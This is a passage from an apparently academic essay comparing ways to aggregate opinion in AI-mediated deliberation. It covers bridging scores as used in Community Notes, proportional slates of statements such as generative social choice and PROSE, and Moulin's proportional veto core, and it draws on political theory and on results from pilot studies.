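where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The term $\mu$ captures how generous raters are in general, and $i_u$ how generous this particular rater is. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a line, and their product is positive when both fall on the same side of its midpoint. Nobody tells the model what the line stands for. The fitting procedure finds whichever one best accounts for the pattern of ratings, and in American data that tends to be political. What remains is $i_n$, the approval that neither generosity nor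 viewpoint explains, and only this number counts as the note's score.

Viewpoint and quality can often explain the same ratings, and the model chooses between them by minimising its squared prediction errors plus a penalty. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each $\mu$, $i_u$ and $i_n$, and 0.03 times the square of each $f$. Suppose only raters at position +1 have seen a note, and all of them found it helpful. For simplicity, set $\mu$ and the raters' generosity to zero. Any two numbers with $i_n+f_n=1$ then fit the ratings perfectly. The penalty weight on $i_n$ is five times the weight on $f_n$, so the total penalty is smallest when $i_n=1/6$ and $f_n=5/6$, which attributes most of the approval to viewpoint. If raters at −1 had also found the note helpful, viewpoint could not have explained both groups' approval, and $i_n$ would have been close to 1. In effect, the model assumes that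 one-sided approval is mostly partisan until raters from the other side have rated the note.

In 2022, a note needed a score of at least 0.40 to appear under a post. The system calculated scores twice, and after the first run it dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. This filter and a similar one for note-writers removed about half of all raters. They were meant to keep careless or hostile users from influencing the scores. Such a filter may also remove people who sincerely and persistently disagree with the emerging consensus.

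Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on Twitter users who had not taken part. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, against close to half of Republicans. An older rule had simply required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". Compared with baselines such as this one, the model's choices gained about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans, so the method narrowed the gap between the parties but left a large one. Seeing a note also made people about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading claim. (An earlier survey put the figure at 41%, but the team had used that survey to choose the algorithm, so the lower number is the better guide.)

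### Counting people and counting groups

Konya and colleagues recognise that the lowest-support formula is a narrow notion of consensus, because it ignores how large the groups are and lets the least agreeable one settle everything. They propose a more general score, a weighted average of the groups' levels of agreement:

$$R_i=\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}},\qquad w_{ij}=e^{\alpha(b_i-a_{ij})}\,s_j^{\,\beta}.$$

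Here $s_j$ is group $j$'s share of the population and $b_i$ is the lowest agreement in any group, as before. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much the least satisfied group matters. That group's exponent is always zero, while every other group loses weight the more it likes the statement. This $\alpha$ plays a similar role to the one in the welfare family, but their values aren't comparable. The parameter $\beta$ sets how much group size matters. At $\beta=1$ groups count in proportion to their size, and at $\beta=0$ they all count the same.

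Applied to the ten people, with clusters of six and four, the formula gives these scores:

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | What it measures | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Overall agreement | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1/2 | Agreement with square-root weights | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0 | Average of the two clusters | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | Softened lowest support | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
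| Infinite | Any | Lowest support | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

If clusters are weighted by size, Q overtakes P once $\alpha$ passes about 0.80. With square-root weights, the threshold is about 0.40. If clusters are weighted equally, P and Q tie at $\alpha=0$, and any concern for the less satisfied cluster makes Q win. Konya and colleagues offer no general way to choose the two numbers. They regard the right metric as an open question whose answer may depend on the situation.

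The square root is a compromise between counting people and counting groups. Weyl and colleagues trace it to the British scientist Lionel Penrose, who proposed it in 1946, and say that Gitcoin, a system for funding open-source software, uses it now. They argue that people in the same group tend to make the same mistakes, so each extra member adds less information than the last. The weighting gives individuals in large groups less influence. At $\alpha=0$, if one cluster is a quarter the size of another, each member of the smaller cluster has twice as much influence as a member of the larger one under square-root weights, and four times as much when clusters count equally.

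Penrose's own argument was about delegates who each cast a whole nation's vote as a block. A voter's chance of tipping the result within a nation is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its population, so weighting delegates by that square root evens out voters' influence across nations. This reasoning doesn't apply to a mediator that uses the share of support within each cluster, because the clusters don't vote as blocks. The argument from shared mistakes still applies, provided that people can be mistaken about the question.

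### Why should support across a divide count for more?

When bridging selects Q, someone has to explain to a1, a2 and a3 why the smaller count should prevail.

One explanation is that groups have claims of their own, beyond the claims of their members. Weyl and colleagues treat communities as no less fundamental than citizens in their model of social media. The view is most plausible in peace talks. If the smaller of two peoples rejects a settlement, the war may well continue however large the combined majority was, and few would say that the smaller group had been outvoted fairly. On this account, a1, a2 and a3 should accept Q because they share a society with another group that also has to live with the result.

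A different explanation treats cross-group support as evidence. When people who rarely agree both find a correction helpful, shared bias is a less likely reason for their approval. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues similarly that corrections approved by people with diverse viewpoints contain information that might change readers' minds. It adds that choosing corrections by crowd vote avoids overt discretion by a platform or a government. This argument doesn't require groups to have rights. It fits Community Notes well, because a note can be right or wrong. It is much weaker for the question of whether 16-year-olds should vote, where there may be no fact for the two sides to converge on.

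Bridging also resembles the "overlapping consensus" that John Rawls described in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Rawls asked how a society with many religions and philosophies could be both just and stable. He answered that citizens can endorse the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. A Catholic and an atheist might both support freedom of conscience, the Catholic because faith must be voluntary and the atheist because there is no religious truth to enforce.

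The resemblance has limits. Rawls was concerned with constitutional essentials and basic justice, and he counted only reasonable outlooks, meaning those whose holders are willing to offer others fair terms of cooperation. He also rejected surveying the views people happen to hold and designing principles to balance them, which he called "political in the wrong way". A bridging formula comes close to doing this. An approval score also cannot show whether a group endorses a statement on principle or accepts it as a truce until the group gets stronger, a distinction that mattered a great deal to Rawls.

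From the late 1960s, the political scientist Arend Lijphart asked why countries such as the Netherlands, Belgium and Switzerland had stayed democratic and stable despite deep religious or linguistic divisions. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), he credited a form of power-sharing with four parts: government by a coalition of all the main groups, a veto for each group on vital matters, a proportional share of seats and public money, and autonomy for each group in its own affairs. Bridging shares little with this system beyond the veto. The lack of autonomy is important. Dutch Catholics and Protestants never had to agree on what schools should teach, because each group ran its own with public funds. A mediator that must return one statement for everybody cannot let groups decide separately in this way.

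John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and former US vice-president, made an older version of the case for bridging in *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851 after his death. He argued that numerical majorities will exploit minorities unless each major interest in society has to consent, a requirement he called the concurrent majority. To the objection that it would lead to deadlock, he replied that juries reach unanimous verdicts because they have to. The minority Calhoun meant to protect was the slaveholding South, and he had told the Senate in 1837 that slavery was "a positive good". Enslaved people made up more than half of South Carolina's population in 1850, but they were not among the interests whose consent he required.

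This history shows that a group veto can protect the groups on the list at the expense of people who aren't on it. It doesn't refute the principle, which was put to much better use in Lijphart's cases.

### Who draws the clusters?

The ten-person example showed that splitting one cluster can change the winner, and there is no neutral way to draw cluster boundaries. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group*, there is no one "right way" to detect opinion groups, which could come from a clustering algorithm or from people's answers to a few hand-picked comments.

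Power-sharing constitutions face the same problem. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Roma and a Jewish citizen of Bosnia and Herzegovina who could not run for the presidency because the constitution reserved it for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Well before the ruling, Lijphart had argued for letting groups define themselves, for instance through the parties people vote for, instead of listing them in law.

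Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, faced this difficulty when they ran dialogues among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. They used three groups instead of the obvious two because Palestinian citizens of Israel may not fully identify with either Israelis or Palestinians. Under the lowest-support formula, having a separate group gave these citizens a veto that they would not have had as members of a larger group.

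Adding more groups would leave fewer people out, but each new group can only reduce a statement's lowest predicted support in any group or leave it unchanged. With groups for age, gender and religiosity as well as nationality, one wrong prediction about a subgroup could eliminate a statement that bridges the main divide. The team therefore also admitted statements that scored well on a version of the Community Notes model. This was sensible, but it meant that a statement could reach the next stage despite a subgroup's low support.

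When an algorithm finds the clusters, the organisers no longer choose the list of groups. But Polis sorts participants into the handful of clusters that best summarise the votes, so a small group with a distinctive grievance may not get its own. The divide that people expect can also be the wrong one. In the 2023 project, support for the guidelines on how chatbots should handle medical questions was 74% among Republicans and 78% among Democrats. An organiser who looked only at party would have missed that support was lowest, at 70%, among women, Black participants, non-religious people and those with no more than a high-school education.

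Some systems predict what each group would value instead of asking its members. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment on X, Facebook and Reddit, one ranking method replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable, interesting and engaging. If the predictions rely on a stereotype of either group, the posts selected as bridging will be ones that would appeal to the stereotypical member.

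### Deadlock and shared prejudice

Bridging favours the status quo when a statement must reach a threshold. Without one, a formula that picks the statement with the highest minimum support across clusters always has a winner, even if that minimum is 5%. Community Notes does have a threshold, and when no note reaches it, the misleading post appears without a correction. Wojcik and colleagues deliberately set a demanding standard because they thought that displaying a bad note would do more damage than missing a good one. Most notes in the 2022 data were highly polarised. Under this standard, people on one side can often keep a correction hidden by not rating it helpful. In a consultation with a threshold, a group that is content with existing policy can likewise block change by withholding support from every proposal for it.

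Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process doesn't directly handle questions that must be decided without consensus. For these, they suggest either replacing the bridging score with a simple count of approvals, or using bridging during the discussion and counting approvals at the end. Both suggestions are workable, but they would leave the final decision to a count of approvals on the questions that divide the groups most, where the argument for protecting the smaller group seemed strongest.

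Bridging can also give high scores to statements that should score badly. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of each of two opposing clusters, and a statement blames that minority for a housing shortage. If 80% of each cluster approves, the statement scores very well, even if every member of the minority rejects it. This repeats the fault in Calhoun's scheme, since the people with most at stake have no cluster of their own. Giving the minority its own cluster would solve the problem, but an organiser would first have to recognise that it needed one.

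Proponents accept that bridging may need outside constraints for this reason. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 compared every clause of the finished guidelines with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found no conflicts. Most comparisons came out neutral, so the test was not demanding for guidelines about chatbots. The test also uses a standard that doesn't depend on the participants' agreement. Anyone who would reject a highly bridging statement for violating human rights already believes that support across divides is not enough to make a result legitimate.

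### What does bridging select in practice?

Critics suspect that bridging rewards blandness. The most direct evidence comes from *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, in which Milli, Thorburn and colleagues examined 70 million web links shared on Facebook. A naive version of bridging could raise the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking, but it could also push down links about controversial topics, probably because people on the left and right can both enjoy a recipe, whereas even a careful article about abortion will please one side more. Milli and colleagues suggest that platforms take topic into account if they want to keep controversial subjects represented.

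This problem should be smaller for a mediator, because all its candidate statements answer the same question. But a statement could still score well by avoiding the part of the question that people disagree about. In a discussion about lowering the voting age to 16, "schools should teach more about politics" may well outscore any statement about whether 16-year-olds should vote.

Bridging may also favour ambiguity, because each side can read its own view into a vague statement. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn et al., 2026) tested this idea, treating a text as ambiguous if people disagree about what it permits in concrete cases. For each case, the paper computed $4\bar x(1-\bar x)$, where $\bar x$ is the average judgement that the text permits it. This is 0 when everyone gives the same clear answer and 1 when opinion is evenly split. The text's ambiguity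 is the average over all cases.

They applied the measure to four Polis consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. Ambiguous comments did not reliably win more support across the two opinion groups in any of them. They also examined statements by the Habermas Machine. As ambiguity rose, fewer people strongly agreed and more were neutral or agreed slightly, while the share who disagreed hardly changed. Ambiguity seems to have weakened supporters' agreement without persuading opponents.

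The finding is useful but not conclusive. Language models role-playing different stakeholders made the judgements, and their ambiguity scores for 20 university speech policies had a rank correlation of only 0.48 with human raters' scores. The data are also observational and not adjusted for factors such as statement length. Finally, participants wrote the Polis comments themselves, whereas a language model drafting statements for broad support might make them vaguer, as *Habermolt*'s results suggest.

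A statement can also be clear and still say little. In the American guidelines on vaccine information, the clause that chatbots should always suggest consulting a medical professional had 94% support. The clause on what to do when medical experts disagree, arguably harder and more important, had 64%.

The peacebuilder dialogues are the best evidence that bridging can produce substantive agreement. About 120 people took part in the final joint round, which ended with five demands to world leaders and five messages to residents of the region. Each of the ten had the agreement of at least 84% of each group. The demands included an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages, and one message called for an end to "occupation and settlement expansion".

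The participants were self-selected peacebuilders, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Israelis and Palestinians in general would agree on. Konya and colleagues present the project as a case study, and it did not compare its selection rule with another. They also warn that methods based only on agreement may favour bland statements.

Their own results show a related weakness in bridging scores, which can differ from how participants rank the statements. The team averaged some of the ranking results across the three groups so that each had equal influence regardless of attendance. The ceasefire demand came first, with at least 92% agreement in each group. Including civil society organisations in peace talks had a higher bridging score, 94%, but came fourth of five, even though the participants work in civil society themselves. Sorting by bridging score alone would have put it above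 the ceasefire. Among the messages to residents, the one about occupation and settlements had the lowest agreement but came second.

Bridging's proponents often answer criticism by comparing bridging with the usual alternative on social media, a feed built to maximise engagement. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) describes Facebook's own tests, in which users saw political comments with positive reactions from diverse people as "healthier" and "good for the community", and the changes raised comment views by 0.69%. The comparison is a fair defence of bridging on a social network. But a mediator's designer is choosing between bridging and other ways of speaking for a group, so an advantage over an engagement-driven feed gives the designer little reason to choose bridging.

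Proponents also say that bridging is meant to make conflict more productive, not to remove it or make everyone agree. For that, people must be able to see what they still disagree about. Weyl and colleagues would therefore pair bridging with "balancing", which means labeling divisive posts as divisive and linking them to the leading posts on the other side. A mediator could do something similar by publishing the main opposing positions next to the common ground. Its designer would then have to decide how many statements to publish and how many each group should get.

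## What does proportional coverage assume?

Proportional coverage gives each group a share of the slate that matches its share of the participants. A statement doesn't need support from other groups to be included. Any set of people who like the same statement counts as a group, so groups can define themselves, as Lijphart wanted, and an analyst doesn't have to list them in advance.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposed the version that the rest of this field builds on. A language model writes statements and predicts how strongly each participant would agree with them, and an algorithm uses its answers to build the slate. If those answers are correct, the slate provably meets a standard of fair representation.

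### How large a group has a claim?

Justified representation, the basic standard, only requires that a slate of $k$ statements not entirely exclude a like-minded group of $n/k$ people. Suppose a slate has three places, and two of three people share one opinion while the third holds another. A slate with one statement for the pair and two for the third person meets the standard because everyone approves of something, even though two thirds of the people get one third of the slate. Hafid and colleagues describe a similar case with seven places, where two popular opinions can satisfy the standard and the other five places can go to anything.

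A stronger standard lets large groups claim several places. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) explains that, roughly, a group that makes up $m/k$ of the participants and agrees on $m$ ideas should get $m$ of the $k$ places. Fish and colleagues object that standards of this kind can favour bland statements when people have graded preferences. Suppose two people share two places. Each has a specific statement that they would score 3 and the other would score 0, and both would give 2 to each of two vaguer statements. If a person's scores for everything on the slate add up, the vague pair gives each of them 4 and the specific pair only 3, so the stronger standard rules out the specific pair. Fish and colleagues prefer the specific pair because they think one statement that expresses a person's view well serves that person better than two that roughly fit. That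 is reasonable for a summary of opinion but less so for a list of demands, since people can want several things at once.

Their own standard, balanced justified representation, gives each person one statement and limits how many people a statement can serve. There must be a way to assign each person $i$ to a statement $\omega(i)$ on the slate so that every statement gets $n/k$ people, rounded up or down, and so that no group $G$, statement $x$ and score $\theta$ meet all three of these conditions:

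$$|G|\ge\frac{n}{k},\qquad u_i(x)\ge\theta\ \text{ for all } i\in G,\qquad u_i(\omega(i))<\theta\ \text{ for all } i\in G.$$

Here $u_i(x)$ is person $i$'s agreement with $x$. The condition rules out any case where a group of at least $n/k$ people would all score some statement at $\theta$ or above, but each of them is assigned a statement they score below $\theta$. The lopsided slate in the three-person case now fails, because one of the pair has to take a statement they reject. Since $n/k$ is 1, that person has a valid complaint even alone.

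The standard still protects less than it may seem, because one satisfied member can defeat a whole group's complaint. A stricter rule would let a group complain whenever all its members prefer some other statement to the ones on the slate. Fish and colleagues prove that sometimes no slate can meet this rule. In their example, a slate of three statements must serve six people in two trios, so one trio gets at most one statement. Preferences within each trio form a cycle, so whichever statement that trio gets, two of its members prefer the same alternative. Those two make up exactly $n/k$ people, which is large enough for a group to complain, so every slate leaves some group with a complaint.

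### Building a slate step by step

The algorithm fills one place at a time. In each round, it queries the model for the statement that maximizes the $n/k$-th highest score among people who don't yet have a statement. It assigns this statement to the $n/k$ of them who like it most and leaves them out of later rounds.

Suppose six people discuss lowering the voting age to 16. The slate has three places, so $n/k$ is 2, and scores run from 0 to 6.

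| Statement | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | p5 | p6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lower it for all elections | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B: lower it for local elections first | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| C: keep it at 18 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| D: teach more politics in schools | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

In the first round, the second-highest scores are 6 for A, 5 for B, and 4 for both C and D, so A gets the first place and is assigned p1 and p2. Among the remaining four people, the second-highest scores for A, B, C and D are 3, 5, 4 and 4, so B gets the second place and is assigned p3 and p4. For p5 and p6, the second-highest scores are 0, 1, 4 and 3, so C gets the last place. Supporters of a lower voting age make up two thirds of the group and get two thirds of the slate.

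D is not selected, although it has both the highest average score (3.8) and the highest minimum score (3). A mediator that had to choose one statement by either measure would have chosen D.

The proof that the slate meets the standard starts with any group of $n/k$ people who would all score some statement $x$ at $\theta$ or above. At the start of the first round in which one of them gets a statement, the whole group is still waiting, so $x$ is available with an $n/k$-th highest score of at least $\theta$. The algorithm picks a statement whose $n/k$-th highest score is at least as high, so this first member scores their statement at $\theta$ or above, and the slate meets the standard for the group. The argument covers every statement anyone could have written, as long as the model finds the best one each round.

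Renumbering the scale cannot change the slate, because the algorithm only checks which scores are higher. This avoids the zero-point problem with inequality aversion. But the algorithm still assumes that one person's 5 is stronger agreement than another's 4.

Finding the best statement is the demanding step because the model has to consider many people's views at once. Fish and colleagues show that with 1,000 participants and five places, no procedure can guarantee even basic justified representation if the model reads only 160 people's views at a time. Each small batch might like a different statement just as much as the one with wide appeal, so the latter might never come up. They consider such cases contrived. If opinions vary along a limited number of dimensions, the model can work from random samples, and the sample size needed doesn't grow with the number of participants.

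### The first pilots

In November 2023, the team asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to individual users, and used GPT-4 to turn the answers into five statements. Another 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 of these people to each statement so as to best fit the ratings. Seventy-five of the 100 said their assigned statement captured their view "perfectly", and 18 said "mostly".

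The topic probably helped. Four of the five statements stressed privacy, and none opposed personalisation outright. Among the seven people who felt less well represented, four didn't trust companies to respect users' privacy choices or keep their data safe, and three thought the advantages of using all available data outweighed the risks. A group needed 20 people to be entitled to a statement, so both of these were too small.

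A second pilot in August 2024 covered abortion, using samples that matched the US population by gender and 2020 vote. Of 100 people, 84 gave their statement one of the top two ratings on a seven-point scale. Three of the five statements were nearly identical defences of legal abortion, one opposed it in most cases, and one took a middle position. To look for groups with a valid complaint, the researchers tested statements from a comparison slate by GPT-4o. The largest such group had five people, who would have given the top rating to a statement calling for a ban in all cases. In the reverse test, the comparison slate left a group of nine. The algorithm therefore seems to have represented people somewhat better, but both groups are well short of 20, so the test doesn't show that GPT-4o's slate broke the standard.

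When most participants share a view, the slate is likely to include near-copies of it. These show a reader how common the view is, but they take up space that could have gone to another position. Hafid and colleagues treat this redundancy as a fault. Their variant counts two opinions as near-copies if almost the same people approve of both, and it replaces a near-copy with a more distinctive opinion whenever the swap keeps the slate balanced.

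### PROSE and imperfect answers

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel with the same main title, handle repetition differently. Their system, PROSE, limits the total number of words instead of fixing the number of statements. With $n$ people and $B$ words, a statement of $c$ words needs about $cn/B$ supporters. If 80 people share 160 words, each person gets two words, so a 40-word statement needs 20 supporters. If nine out of ten people hold one opinion and the other person holds the opposite, the nine get nine tenths of the words, in one long statement or several short ones.

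The sequel also works out how the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. Suppose its predictions of people's scores are off by at most $\beta$. When it searches for a popular statement, it finds one with at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the supporters that the best statement would have, though their scores may fall short of the target by up to $\delta$. Because the model may write too briefly, this comparison covers only statements up to a fraction $\mu$ of the permitted length. The guarantee then protects a group only if it is at least $1/(\gamma\mu)$ times the usual size and its members all score their own statements more than $2\beta+\delta$ below $\theta$.

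For example, let $\beta=1$, $\gamma=0.8$, $\delta=0$ and $\mu=1$. A group that would normally need 20 people now needs 25. If all 25 would give some missing statement a 6, the guarantee ensures only that at least one of them has a statement they score 4 or more. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reduce the loss of $2\beta+\delta$.

The theorem requires a limit on every prediction error, but experiments usually report the average error. In the abortion pilot, GPT-4o's predictions were off by 0.93 points on average, so some were off by more, and a single error of three points would make $2\beta$ as wide as the seven-point scale. In simulations with artificial errors, the slates did much better than the worst case, and newer models should make smaller errors. Still, an organiser who doesn't know the largest error cannot tell how strong the guarantee is in a particular consultation.

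Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard, "trust, but verify", that doesn't depend on the model's accuracy because the final test uses real votes. Participants would vote on one another's proposals alongside the slate, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if no proposal gave a large enough group a valid complaint. This check can catch only omissions that some participant has put into words.

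Boehmer and colleagues tested PROSE on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 people from a Polis consultation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Each cell below gives the average score, from 1 to 6, for people's assigned statements, followed by the share of 100 alternative statements that gave some group a valid complaint.

| Method | Birth control, balanced | Birth control, imbalanced | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
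|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42; 19% | 3.87; 14% | 3.39; 10% | 3.54; 5% |
| PROSE with five statements of any length | 3.05; 31% | 3.11; 34% | 3.20; 20% | 2.76; 22% |
| Clustering, then one statement per cluster | 3.14; 30% | 3.28; 23% | 3.02; 17% | 2.79; 37% |
| One prompt with everyone's texts | 2.76; 65% | 3.10; 36% | 2.75; 39% | 3.06; 13% |
| One prompt with only the topic | 2.58; 68% | 2.77; 41% | 3.15; 19% | 2.54; 32% |

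PROSE came first on both measures in every case. The five-statement version did worse even though its slates were two to three times as long, partly because some people were left with a statement that hardly fitted them. On the obesity reviews, a model given only the topic came close to PROSE, and the difference in average score was not statistically significant.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the scores came from GPT-4o with a different prompt, not from the people who wrote the texts. The standard is also all-or-nothing, so a slate fails if there is one valid complaint. By these scores, every PROSE slate failed under the assignment of people that PROSE had used. The results support proportional algorithms as a better way to use a language model than asking it for a proportional summary, but they don't show that the slates were proportional in the exact sense.

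### Mill's case for representing everyone

Proportional coverage assumes that a result is legitimate when people can find their own view in it, with space in proportion to that view's support. The idea comes from the nineteenth-century campaign for proportional representation. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill backed a voting system devised by the lawyer Thomas Hare, which set a quota equal to the number of voters divided by the number of seats, or $n/k$. A candidate who reached the quota won a seat, and surplus votes passed to those voters' next choices. The algorithm of Fish and colleagues likewise stops counting people once they have a representative.

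Mill valued the system because every minority above a certain size would have members of parliament in proportion to its numbers, and each member would speak for a unanimous constituency. The people assigned to a statement are meant to be such a constituency. But Mill's voters picked their own representatives, whereas the algorithm assigns people to statements and can leave the last few with one they dislike.

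In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill argues that the minority in a deliberating body "must of course be overruled", but that this is no reason to deny it representatives. He explains in an earlier chapter why the losers should accept this. In a good parliament, he says, everyone can count on finding somebody who speaks their mind, and people whose opinion loses can at least be satisfied that others heard it and set it aside for what they thought were better reasons.

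A slate delivers only part of this. It puts a minority's opinion on record, but nobody has to answer it.

Proportionality also leaves open how much each person should count. Mill wanted to give the better educated extra votes, which is compatible with Hare's quota. Fish and colleagues count everyone equally, and that choice needs a separate defence, perhaps the argument from equal respect that supports majority rule.

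### Who is too small to count?

On a slate of five statements, a group must make up 20% of the participants to be guaranteed a statement. By comparison, a party in the Netherlands needs about 0.67% of the national vote to enter the 150-seat lower house, and the usual threshold in Germany is 5%. A smaller group can still get a statement, but only if larger groups leave room for it.

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* points out that the number of places on the slate can depend simply on how many ideas fit comfortably on a screen. In that case, a layout decision determines which minorities have a right to appear. Doubling the slate to ten statements would halve the threshold, but readers would have twice as many to read, much of the slate being near-copies of the majority view.

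The word limit in PROSE partly addresses the exclusion of small groups, because a small group's share of the words can still cover a short statement. At two words per person, four people out of 80 get eight words, which is enough to state a position but rarely enough to explain it, and unfamiliar positions tend to need more explanation. Somebody also has to set the limit. A mediator could reduce the problem by publishing a short slate with a much longer one behind it, so that people whose group is too small for the short slate could still find their view in the longer one.

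### Views that earn a place but shouldn't

If 20 of 100 participants agree that immigrants should lose the right to a fair trial, and care about this most, a five-statement slate must include their view or something they like as much. Bridging would normally exclude such a statement if a cluster firmly rejected it. Proportional coverage has no such filter because it does not depend on what participants think of other people's statements.

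One reply is that a slate can represent a view without endorsing it. Officials and opponents may need to know that a fifth of the public holds the view, and leaving it out wouldn't change anyone's mind. Mill wanted opinions in parliament partly so that adversaries could test them. This reply works for a report on what people think. It works less well when an organiser presents the slate as the group's recommendations, or when a statement is factually false, because readers may take inclusion as a sign of merit.

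Organisers can also restrict what counts as a possible statement. Fish and colleagues already limit the choice to well-formed statements that are on topic, and a rule against violating basic rights could work similarly. The proof would still hold, but only among the permitted statements, so people with a forbidden view could no longer rely on it. Such a rule would at least be public. A language model that softens extreme opinions or declines to write them would have a similar effect without anyone deciding on it, and participants would have trouble noticing.

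### Representing without deciding

The most serious objection is that a slate leaves the hard choice to somebody else. A legislator who reads the five statements on abortion learns more about public opinion but still has to decide what the law should be. The slate may even give the legislator more freedom, since politicians on either side could quote the statement they like and call it the voice of the public.

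Boehmer and colleagues accept the limit and describe their work as "at most intended to inform decision making". This fits Mill's division of labour, in which proportional representation determines who takes part and a majority then decides. A citizens' assembly could use a slate to set its agenda, debate each statement and finish with a vote. The vote would need its own justification, but minorities would have had a fair hearing first. A ministry that only had to receive the slate could ignore most of it, so the hearing would give minorities a reason to accept the outcome only if decision-makers had to respond to every statement, including those they rejected.

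Some decisions can themselves be proportional, as when a city divides a budget among projects. Boehmer and colleagues hope eventually to extend their method to such budgets, although GPT-4o could not design affordable projects that voters would want. Recurring decisions can also be shared proportionally over time. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies fixed rules that rank items by weighted criteria, as a food charity might rank the places it could deliver to. Suppose 70% of people want one set of weights and 30% want exactly the opposite. Averaging the weights reproduces the majority's ranking every time. Baharav and colleagues instead treat each set of weights as a direction in space and average the angles between them. In the long run, their rule agrees with the majority on 70% of pairwise comparisons and with the minority on 30%.

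The result holds if the items' features are spread evenly in all directions. No fixed rule of this kind can guarantee everyone's share within each batch. When the two sides are exactly opposed, the rule reaches its 30% by giving weight to some factor that neither side cares about, so the minority gets its share of agreements partly by luck and not because anyone took its reasons into account.

Proportional coverage doesn't help a group that has to issue one statement on one occasion, because it has no slate to divide and no series of decisions to balance. The group could still divide the power to block statements, and some theorists propose dividing it in proportion to each subgroup's size.

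## Can every minority be given a fair share of the veto?

The idea of sharing out veto power is older than AI mediators. In 1978 the economist Dennis Mueller described a way to choose a public project in which every voter makes one proposal, the status quo is added, and the voters take turns striking out the option they like least. There is one more option than there are voters, so exactly one survives, and it is nobody's last choice. Hervé Moulin extended the idea from individuals to groups in 1981. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes Moulin's version as a definition of common ground for systems like the Habermas Machine.

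### How a share of the veto works

Moulin's proportional veto core is the set of options that no group can block when each group's blocking power matches its size. With $n$ people and $m$ statements, a group of $g$ people has

$$v(g)=\left\lceil \frac{mg}{n}\right\rceil-1$$

vetoes, where the brackets mean rounding up. The group blocks a statement if it has enough vetoes to remove everything except statements that all its members like better. Among ten people with ten statements, three people have two vetoes, so they can block a statement only if all three rank the same eight statements above it.

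Suppose everyone in cluster a of the ten-person example ranks P above Q above R, and everyone in cluster b ranks them in reverse, which fits their approvals. With three statements, a group needs four people to have one veto and seven to have two. The four members of cluster b block P, which they all rank last, and the six members of cluster a block R. No group can block Q, so Q is the only statement in the core, although six of the ten people rank P first. If one member of cluster b adopted cluster a's ranking, seven people would have two vetoes and could remove both Q and R. The remaining three would have no veto, so P would win.

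Bridging also selected Q, but the veto core, like proportional coverage, does not require an analyst to define the clusters. Moulin proved that at least one statement always survives the vetoes, and that any other anonymous division of vetoes that excludes more statements will sometimes exclude all of them.

The method needs rankings, while platforms such as Polis collect only approvals. An organiser could turn approvals into rankings by breaking ties arbitrarily, but people would then veto options they never objected to. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) gives a case in which three voters each strike out a different option only because the tie-break put it last.

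### Blocking among endless statements

A language model can write endlessly many statements, so nobody can count them all. Chooi and colleagues replace the count with a probability distribution over possible statements, such as the output of a language model on a fixed prompt. A group $T$ blocks a statement if all its members prefer every statement in some set $S$ to it, and

$$\mu(S)>1-\frac{|T|}{n}+\epsilon,$$

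where $\mu(S)$ is the probability that a newly drawn statement belongs to $S$. At $\epsilon=0$, 30% of the participants must agree on more than 70% of the output. The tolerance $\epsilon$ makes blocking harder, and at 0.1 they must agree on more than 80%. Some tolerance is necessary because the strict core can be empty when there are infinitely many statements. If everyone always prefers a statement further down an endless list, then no statement is safe.

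A statement's critical $\epsilon$ is the smallest tolerance at which no group can block it, and lower is better. It equals the largest value of $|T|/n+\mu(S)-1$ over all objecting groups, or zero if no value is positive. If 30% of people all prefer the same 80% of the output to a statement, its critical $\epsilon$ is at least 0.10.

To find a statement with a low critical $\epsilon$, the algorithm draws a batch of statements from the distribution. A randomly chosen participant removes the statement they like least, and the algorithm repeats this step with a newly drawn participant each time until one statement remains.

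The survivor is in the core of the batch. Suppose, for example, that the batch has ten statements, so there are nine strikes, and three of the nine strikers want to block the survivor. To do so, they would need seven statements that all three prefer to it. But each of them struck out another statement while the survivor was still available, so each liked the survivor better than the statement they removed. That rules out those three statements and the survivor itself, which leaves at most six, so the three strikers cannot block it.

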